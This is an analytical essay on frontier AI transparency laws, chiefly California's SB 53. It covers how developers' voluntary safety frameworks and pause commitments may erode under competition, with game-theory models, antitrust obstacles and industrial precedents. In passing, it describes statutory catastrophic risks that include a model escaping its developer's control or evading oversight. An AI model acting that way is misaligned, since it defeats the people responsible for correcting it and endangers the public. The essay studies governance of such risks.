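# Frontier AI transparency laws as a way to keep developers from abandoning their safety commitments

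## Voluntary safety frameworks and the case for writing them into law

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report on those risks as new models appear. Companies still choose their own safeguards. California passed the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025) announced the signing on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

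The largest developers were already voluntarily doing much of what SB 53 requires. Since 2023 they have published safety frameworks, which describe how each company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Supporters of the law argued that developers abandon such promises when rivals gain by moving faster or spending less on safety, and that a legal duty to publish the promises makes them harder to abandon. That argument can now be checked against developers' conduct, because some changed their commitments before the law applied to them and some after.

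### What a framework promises

Most frameworks centre on a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. This condition is called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that researches the safety of frontier models, quotes the wording. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and "counterfactual" means beyond what that person could have got from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe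 harm before it deploys the model, and suitable security controls while it develops it. A model reaches the higher "Critical" level if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The last step is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are missing. This is the expensive step, because a company that keeps the promise holds back a model it has already paid for while its rivals sell theirs. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight.

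All twelve frameworks also provide for updates, and companies do make them. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026. Developers learn more about the risks and about their own tests, so a framework that never changed would probably be a bad one. But revisions make it harder to hold companies to their word, because a revision can improve the framework, weaken its commitments or do some of both.

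### How the practice spread

METR introduced the idea of voluntary safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI adopted its own the same year. The practice became closer to an industry norm on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

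AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the signatories' promise, which was not legally binding, to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They were to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk under the threshold. The companies also expected their approaches to change, and promised to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". They made this promise a year and a half before any American law required them to explain such changes publicly.

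Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices.

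Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments the day they were announced and said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a field this young, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most significant actions, including pausing, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether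 they have kept their promises. Some commitments had weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company keeps no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

### What a law adds

California's legislators started from the same complaint. They wrote in one of the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting in a way "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

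According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and post any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The committee called this a "very light-touch approach". The state sets no standard for the safeguards a framework must contain. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns.

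Under SB 53, a developer that rewrites its safety framework must publish the new version and justify the change. A developer can also go back on its framework by leaving the text alone and no longer following it. That breaks the law, but somebody has to find out. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this its main objection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025). The group wrote that the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

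### Two versions of the argument

People who say that transparency laws protect safety commitments may mean that the laws stop developers from dropping their commitments unnoticed or, more strongly, that the laws stop developers from dropping them at all. Several supporters have switched between these claims, sometimes within a paragraph.

Anthropic has made the argument more directly than any other developer. When it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that without the bill, competition could give labs more and more reason to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". With it, they would have a level playing field "where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". That remedy covers only disclosure, although the worry was about safety programs too. Two days later, *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025), an article on the technology site eWeek, attributed to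 Anthropic the somewhat stronger claim that the bill "stops rivals from rolling back safety commitments to gain an edge".

By December Anthropic's wording was more careful. In a post accompanying its new Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to satisfy SB 53, the company wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly" as models grow more capable or competition intensifies. The word "quietly" makes this a weaker claim. It may be even weaker because "these commitments" refers back to "achievable transparency practices", such as publishing a framework and releasing system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that accompany new models. On a strict reading, Anthropic was claiming only that companies can't quietly stop these disclosures, and the post offers no assurance about any particular safeguard. Anthropic also wrote that the RSP would remain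 a voluntary policy alongside the compliance document.

Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote SB 53, also moved from a stronger formulation to a weaker one. In his press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to developers' pledges to test their models and establish safety protocols. Codifying those pledges would ordinarily mean making it illegal to break them.

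In October, after SB 53 was signed, Wiener described it in weaker terms on the law podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He recalled that people in the AI industry had first come to him because they worried about relying on "non-binding pledges". His previous bill, SB 1047, would have exposed developers to liability if they skipped safety testing and something went wrong, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, Wiener said, is "not mandating what they have to do"; it only requires developers to disclose what they have chosen. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and co-host, asked whether a developer could simply declare that it had no safety policy, and whether the theory was that embarrassment would keep companies from doing so. Wiener agreed that such a company would have to say so publicly. "There will be blowback", he said, and he expected few developers or none to try it.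 He therefore presented the law as requiring only disclosure, while predicting that disclosure would lead most or all developers to have a safety policy.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how transparency laws might keep developers to their safety commitments. It is the final report of the academics and policy experts Newsom convened after his veto, and was published on 17 June 2025. The report does not endorse any bill, but it says that where competition discourages companies from taking part in safety frameworks, policy incentives can ensure that developers "create and follow through on stated safety practices". It argues that once companies disclose their safety measures and someone verifies them, "deviations would be apparent and could attract greater scrutiny", so each company has a reason to match the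 best practice of its peers instead of undercutting it.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote explicitly that transparency alone is not enough and that independent parties should check what developers say. As a warning, they cited the tobacco industry, which funded public doubt about the harms of smoking while its own research confirmed them. SB 53 adopted their disclosure proposals, but its final version left out the audits. The working group's report therefore gives the law less support on the stronger claim, that disclosure will keep developers to their safety commitments, than the shared phrase "trust but verify" suggests.

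Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also leaned towards the stronger claim. In October 2025 he told TechCrunch, in an article reprinted in AI News' *California's new AI safety law shows regulation and innovation don't have to clash* (2025), that developers were already doing what the bill required, but that some had begun to "skimp in some areas". He thought such bills mattered for that reason, which presumably means the bill has to make companies skimp less, not just let the public watch them. Stelling and colleagues limited their argument to visibility, saying that if a company states in advance how much risk it will accept, outsiders can use that statement to see when its standards slip.

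Other developers gave different reasons for welcoming the law. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law* quotes OpenAI praising "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" and Meta calling the act "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. In these remarks, neither company claimed that the law would hold developers to their promises.

The difference between the two claims matters most when a developer retreats openly. Suppose a company publishes a new version of its framework without the pause commitment, posts a justification within 30 days and carries on. The weaker claim, that the law makes retreats visible, still holds because everyone can see what happened. The stronger claim, that the law deters retreats, fails unless the prospect of having to explain itself made the company give up less than it wanted to, which is hard to observe from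 outside. A company that breaks its framework without changing it also tests the weaker claim, because the case shows whether anyone notices.

Wiener has since asked for more than disclosure. On 4 September 2026, he joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws, in calling on the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Wiener's announcement, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), specified that the agreement should be independently verified.

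## Why competition could wear commitments down, and what a law must do to stop it

The case for transparency laws assumes that pressure from rivals leads developers to weaken their safety practices (competitive erosion) and that publicity slows this down. A small model helps show when both assumptions would be right. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

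### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B have published identical safety frameworks. Each decides whether to keep its safeguards or drop them, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below cover everything a company cares about, including profit, market position and safety.

| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
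| A drops them | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If company B keeps its safeguards, company A gets 3 points by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them, perhaps because it can release its next model months earlier. If B drops its safeguards, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. A therefore gains one point by dropping its safeguards whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop them and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither company is careless or dishonest.

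The payoffs are invented, so the argument depends on whether real ones resemble them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They wrote that the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns, so even a company founded on safety has to act like a profit maximiser to stay at the frontier. Senior employees of several leading labs have described the same pressure. In a July 2026 statement quoted by the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

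Competition could also strengthen safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom", but that his company had tried to start a "race to the top" by getting AI companies to compete on safety. In the table, this would happen if customers, employees or investors rewarded safeguards by more than one point, because each company would then keep them whatever its rival did. Amodei also argued that developers must now slow down, which suggests he does not expect a race to the top to be enough by itself.

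### When keeping a promise pays

Now suppose that a company pays a price if someone catches it breaking its promise. Let F be the penalty the state imposes, R the loss of reputation, and p the probability that someone detects the breach. If B keeps its safeguards and A drops its own, A can expect 4 − p(F + R). A gets 3 by keeping them, so keeping pays when

3 ≥ 4 − p(F + R), or p(F + R) ≥ 1.

If B has already dropped its safeguards, A compares 1 with 2 − p(F + R) and arrives at the same condition. More generally, where g is the gain from dropping the safeguards, a company does at least as well by keeping its promise when

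p(F + R) ≥ g.

The expected loss from breaking the promise must be at least as large as the gain. If F and R add up to 2, the public or the regulator must catch at least half of all breaches. If they catch only one in five, F and R must add up to at least 5.

Using a single p for both the fine and the reputational loss, R, is a simplification, because a journalist may discover a lapse that a state Attorney General cannot prove in court. The reputational loss is then more likely than the fine. It is probably also larger, since SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Most of the deterrence for a frontier developer therefore has to come from R.

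### What a disclosure duty changes

Without a transparency law, a developer can stop following part of its framework and hope nobody notices. Suppose p is 0.2, R is 2 and F is zero. The expected cost is 0.4, less than the one-point gain, so the developer drops the safeguard.

A disclosure duty raises p by giving outsiders a dated text to compare with the developer's conduct. It probably also raises R, because hiding a change that the law required the developer to publish looks worse than changing course. If p rises to 0.6 and R to 2.5, and the state adds a small fine of 0.1, the expected cost is 1.56, and the developer does better by keeping its promise than by secretly breaking it.

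But the developer can also drop the safeguard openly, by publishing and justifying a weaker framework. It then faces no fine, only harm to its reputation. That harm may well be smaller than the harm from getting caught, since the developer chooses the timing and gives its own account of the reasons. If the harm is 0.7, the developer still gains by dropping the safeguard, so the duty has made the retreat public without preventing it.

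A good explanation can considerably reduce the damage to a company's reputation when it drops a commitment. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, reacted negatively at first. They wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and that dropping it made such a release more likely. After studying the new policy they became more positive, partly because they thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to keep a commitment it would not honour. Their reasoning is sensible, and they had never thought a pause likely. Their change of view also shows that an open retreat can do less damage than a company's critics might expect, even among readers who know the subject well.

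Disclosure can also work through rivals. Developers do not play the game once, because each new generation of models brings the same choice again. Suppose each company keeps its safeguards until it notices that the other has dropped them, and then drops its own for good. A company that cheats gets 4 per round until its rival notices, and 2 per round afterwards. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a company values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now, and let k be the number of rounds before the rival notices. Keeping the safeguards, for 3 every round, pays when

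3 ≥ 4(1 − dᵏ) + 2dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ ½.

If the rival notices a broken promise after one round, d needs to be only 0.5. If it takes four rounds, d must be about 0.84, so the companies have to be much more patient for the promises to hold. Faster disclosure can therefore protect safeguards without any fine, provided both companies would prefer mutual restraint to a race. This does not work if a developer believes the next model will decide the race, because it then has little reason to care about later rounds.

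### What a commitment device needs

A commitment device is an arrangement that leaves someone worse off if they later break a promise they make now. A safety framework is a commitment device only if its promises are specific enough for people to agree on whether the company has kept them, and outsiders can see a breach. The company must also be worse off if it abandons a promise, including by rewriting it.

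The remaining condition is that rivals have comparable obligations. Suppose the state could fine A heavily enough to hold it to its promise but had no power over B. A would keep its safeguards, B would drop its own, and A would get 1, the worst result in the table. The public might gain little if customers then moved to B. A would also have a strong reason to lobby against the law or avoid making such promises in future.

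Developers have tried to protect themselves from that result with competitor clauses, which let them relax their requirements if a rival proceeds without comparable safeguards. Williams and Freund recount that the clause in Anthropic's original RSP covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

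A clause like this makes a promise easier to keep, because the company no longer risks being the only one to hold back. It also makes the promise less specific, because the company itself judges whether its rivals' safeguards are equivalent, and commercial pressure gives it a reason to judge them harshly. A transparency law helps by giving everyone better evidence about what rivals do, but it cannot strengthen the rivals' safeguards.

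### Four ways a promise can give way

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge until a certain safeguard is ready. Its next model scores 60, and the safeguard is late.

The company can release the model anyway, which is a breach. It can read the commitment narrowly, releasing the model to business customers and saying that "release" only ever meant release to the general public. It can amend the commitment, raising the limit from 50 to 70 before the launch. Or it may have protected itself years earlier by writing only that it "may consider" delaying a release "where appropriate", which is so vague that releasing the model wouldn't breach it.

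Gallagher similarly sorts recent cases by whether companies evaded, ignored or changed their rules, and separately complains that the rules were inadequate to begin with. Gallagher wrote for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that made some of the allegations itself, so the categories are more useful than the verdicts on individual cases.

A law that requires companies to follow their published frameworks makes breaking them riskier. It does less to stop a company from reading its commitments narrowly, because the state has to persuade a court that the company's interpretation is wrong, and the company may honestly have meant what it now says it meant. A company can also still lawfully amend its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. The law may even encourage vague drafting, because legal penalties for breaking a promise give a company's lawyers a new reason to remove anything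 definite from it. Companies have the same incentive when they write American privacy policies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can treat a company's failure to follow its own privacy policy as deception, but for most businesses no federal law dictates what the policy must promise, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

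So a law that only makes companies keep their commitments may lead them to make fewer. Gallagher's stronger prediction, that a system of self-authored rules "will converge on the weakest rules", goes too far. A company that gains customers or staff from a demanding framework has a reason to keep it, and nothing in the model implies that this reward must always be too small.

A legislature that wants to prevent vague drafting has to let someone other than the company write the minimum standard. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where an independent board overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against. Gallagher attributes to the policy writer Dean Ball the opposing view that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that it is arguably a strength that SB 53 prescribes none. Both concerns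 are reasonable, because an outdated rule can force companies to spend money on the wrong safeguard and a flexible rule lets them spend nothing.

### Does the prisoner's dilemma fit?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's RSP, thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for today's race. He argues that if one of the leading companies paused, some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity, whereas people usually assume they would see it as a warning. He does not name the companies.

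A company's wish to exploit a rival's pause is consistent with the model, since B gets its best payoff in the table, 4, when A keeps its safeguards and B does not. The objection matters only if B would also reject a deal for both companies to hold back. A company in second place might well reject such a deal, since a joint pause could keep it in second place.

Suppose B gets 4 if only A keeps its safeguards, 3 if both drop them, 2 if both keep them and 1 if only B keeps them. A's payoffs are the same as before. B now prefers that both drop their safeguards rather than both keep them, which game theorists call deadlock. So A cannot persuade B to keep its safeguards by offering an agreement or by threatening to drop its own. Dropping the safeguards now gains B two points whatever A does, so a law would have to raise p(F + R) to at least 2.

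This is a problem for a law that relies on reputation, because a company that has never marketed itself as cautious has little reputation for caution to lose. F would have to provide more of the deterrence. If Karnofsky is right, disclosure is less useful against the companies that matter most, and the argument for heavier penalties or common minimum safeguards is stronger.

The evidence on whether developers would rather slow down together than race is mixed. On 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani. If they meant it, these four companies prefer joint restraint to a race, as players in a prisoner's dilemma do. But agreeing in public is easy. All four are also established developers with a lead to protect, so their statements aren't evidence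 of what a company hoping to overtake them would prefer.

Anthropic has not described the race consistently either. Williams and Freund report that the company's main justification for revising the RSP was a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint makes sense only if others match it. That is close to the model Karnofsky rejects. Williams and Freund accept this argument and conclude that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for stronger regulation. The same conclusion follows from Karnofsky's view, because a rival that wants to race will stop only if it is forced to.

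### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma would normally sign a contract that penalizes whoever breaks it. In the United States, competitors who do this risk breaking antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to improve their products more slowly closely resembles one.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a day later that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

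On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent other paying subscribers nationwide, and want an injunction and damages of three times the proven loss. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly than competition would have required leaves customers with less for their money. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports to allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan reports that it contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

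The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani reports that they object only to private agreements between companies, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In the game, a company can therefore slow down alone and get a payoff of 1, but agreeing with the others to slow down, which would raise everyone's payoff from 2 to 3, exposes it to a lawsuit. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the suit may make lawyers at other companies wary of such agreements.

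An antitrust waiver would remove this obstacle, but it has little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration thinks the established companies want protection from competitors, judging by the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

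Antitrust specialists have been less hostile to cooperation itself. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance how it views a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) in doubting that an agency or court may weigh safety against lost competition at all. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths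 To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the fight over a waiver suggests.

Legislation avoids most of this difficulty because a statute can impose a duty on each developer separately, so developers don't need to agree with one another. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulating AI in advance to changing antitrust law. But the content of the duty matters. If a law requires every company to follow its own framework, they all have the same legal obligation, but their safeguards remain as different as they were before.

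### Precedents in chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry once tried something similar to voluntary safety frameworks. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

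Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check the result. When King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the industry association that ran it had not expelled anyone for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox noted that the association had so little control partly because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

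King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

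Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for yearly changes. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about any claim that Responsible Care had slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it had not sped it up.

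The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions as a whole did fall by nearly half. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Other possible explanations are that members reported their emissions more carefully or had already made the easiest cuts. The statistical models also explained less than a tenth of the variation in improvement between companies.

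Like AI developers, the chemical companies wrote their own targets, judged their own progress and gained respectability by taking part. An important difference is that outsiders could check the chemical companies' results, because federal law made every large plant report its emissions. A published safety framework resembles the Responsible Care codes more than those emissions reports. To raise p, a transparency law has to make companies report what happened, including test results and incidents, as well as what they plan to do.

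The nuclear industry got better results from self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", gave the institute something close to a large F, while the inspections raised p.

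The nuclear companies also had less to gain by cutting corners, because there were fewer of them and regulation limited the competition between them. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers too, but they compete hard, so g is large. King and Lenox hypothesised from the contrast that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in its success.

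Responsible Care later moved in that direction. By October 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

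## What California's SB 53 fixes in place and what it leaves open

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) goes further than Responsible Care did because it requires developers to report some of what they have done as well as what they plan to do. The bill puts most of the developers' duties in section 22757.12 of the state's business code and the penalties in section 22757.15.

### Who has to comply

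The act applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Only "large frontier developers" must publish a framework. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press identified five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

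Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about each new model and making no false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller company that broke these rules could not be fined under it. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this focus on size because small companies can also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Their objection also matters for competition, because an exempt rival can drop its safeguards without telling anyone.

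The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The act mostly doesn't cover safeguards against smaller harms.

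### A framework the company must follow

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" make a company's own promises enforceable. The equivalent sentence in the July 2025 draft, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), does not include them, although "implement" may have had much the same effect.

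Under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting capability thresholds and testing whether models reach them
3. applying safeguards based on those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
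5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

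A company has to address every topic SB 53 lists, but it sets its own thresholds and chooses the safeguards for each. It does not have to promise to pause if those safeguards are late.

The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material" modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and no official has to approve the change.

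### Reports, statements and redactions

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Outsiders can use these reports to compare a company's promises with its own account of what it did.

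The duty applies only when a company makes a model available to third parties. For models it uses internally, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A company that stops following its own rules for internal models may therefore have to reveal something to the state, but it risks little damage to its reputation unless someone leaks the information.

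Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, their management of it, or their compliance with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly but wrongly believes it is following its framework might avoid a fine for saying so and still owe one for failing to comply.

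Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. The San Francisco Public Press points out that the act gives officials no authority to review what companies have redacted, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted plans.

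### Whistleblowers and the Attorney General

Since nobody routinely inspects the companies, the state depends heavily on employees to report violations. The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has violated the act.

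The second ground fills a gap that the governor's working group had identified. The group noted, in a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that releasing a model in breach of a company's safety policy may not break any law, and that many whistleblower protections cover only illegal conduct. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its framework does break the law, so employees outside the safety teams can rely on California's general whistleblower statute when they report it. A late amendment removed the act's protection for contractors, and the committee pointed out that this leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave.

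Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. The penalty section provides only for fines and gives the state no power to stop a release, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction.

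### Four ways to drop a safeguard

Suppose a company's framework promises outside experts four weeks to test every new model for biological weapons risks before release. A rival is about to launch a model, so the company wants to release its own after one week of testing.

Suppose a company's safety framework promises outside evaluators four weeks to test a model, but the company gives them less. It has then broken its framework and therefore SB 53. It must also publish a transparency report that covers the role of outside evaluators. Stating the true length of the tests would make the breach public, and claiming four weeks would be a second violation. The company's best chance of avoiding both outcomes is to write that outside experts tested the model and leave out how long they had. SB 53 requires only a summary, so this omission might go unnoticed until a tester or an employee spoke up.

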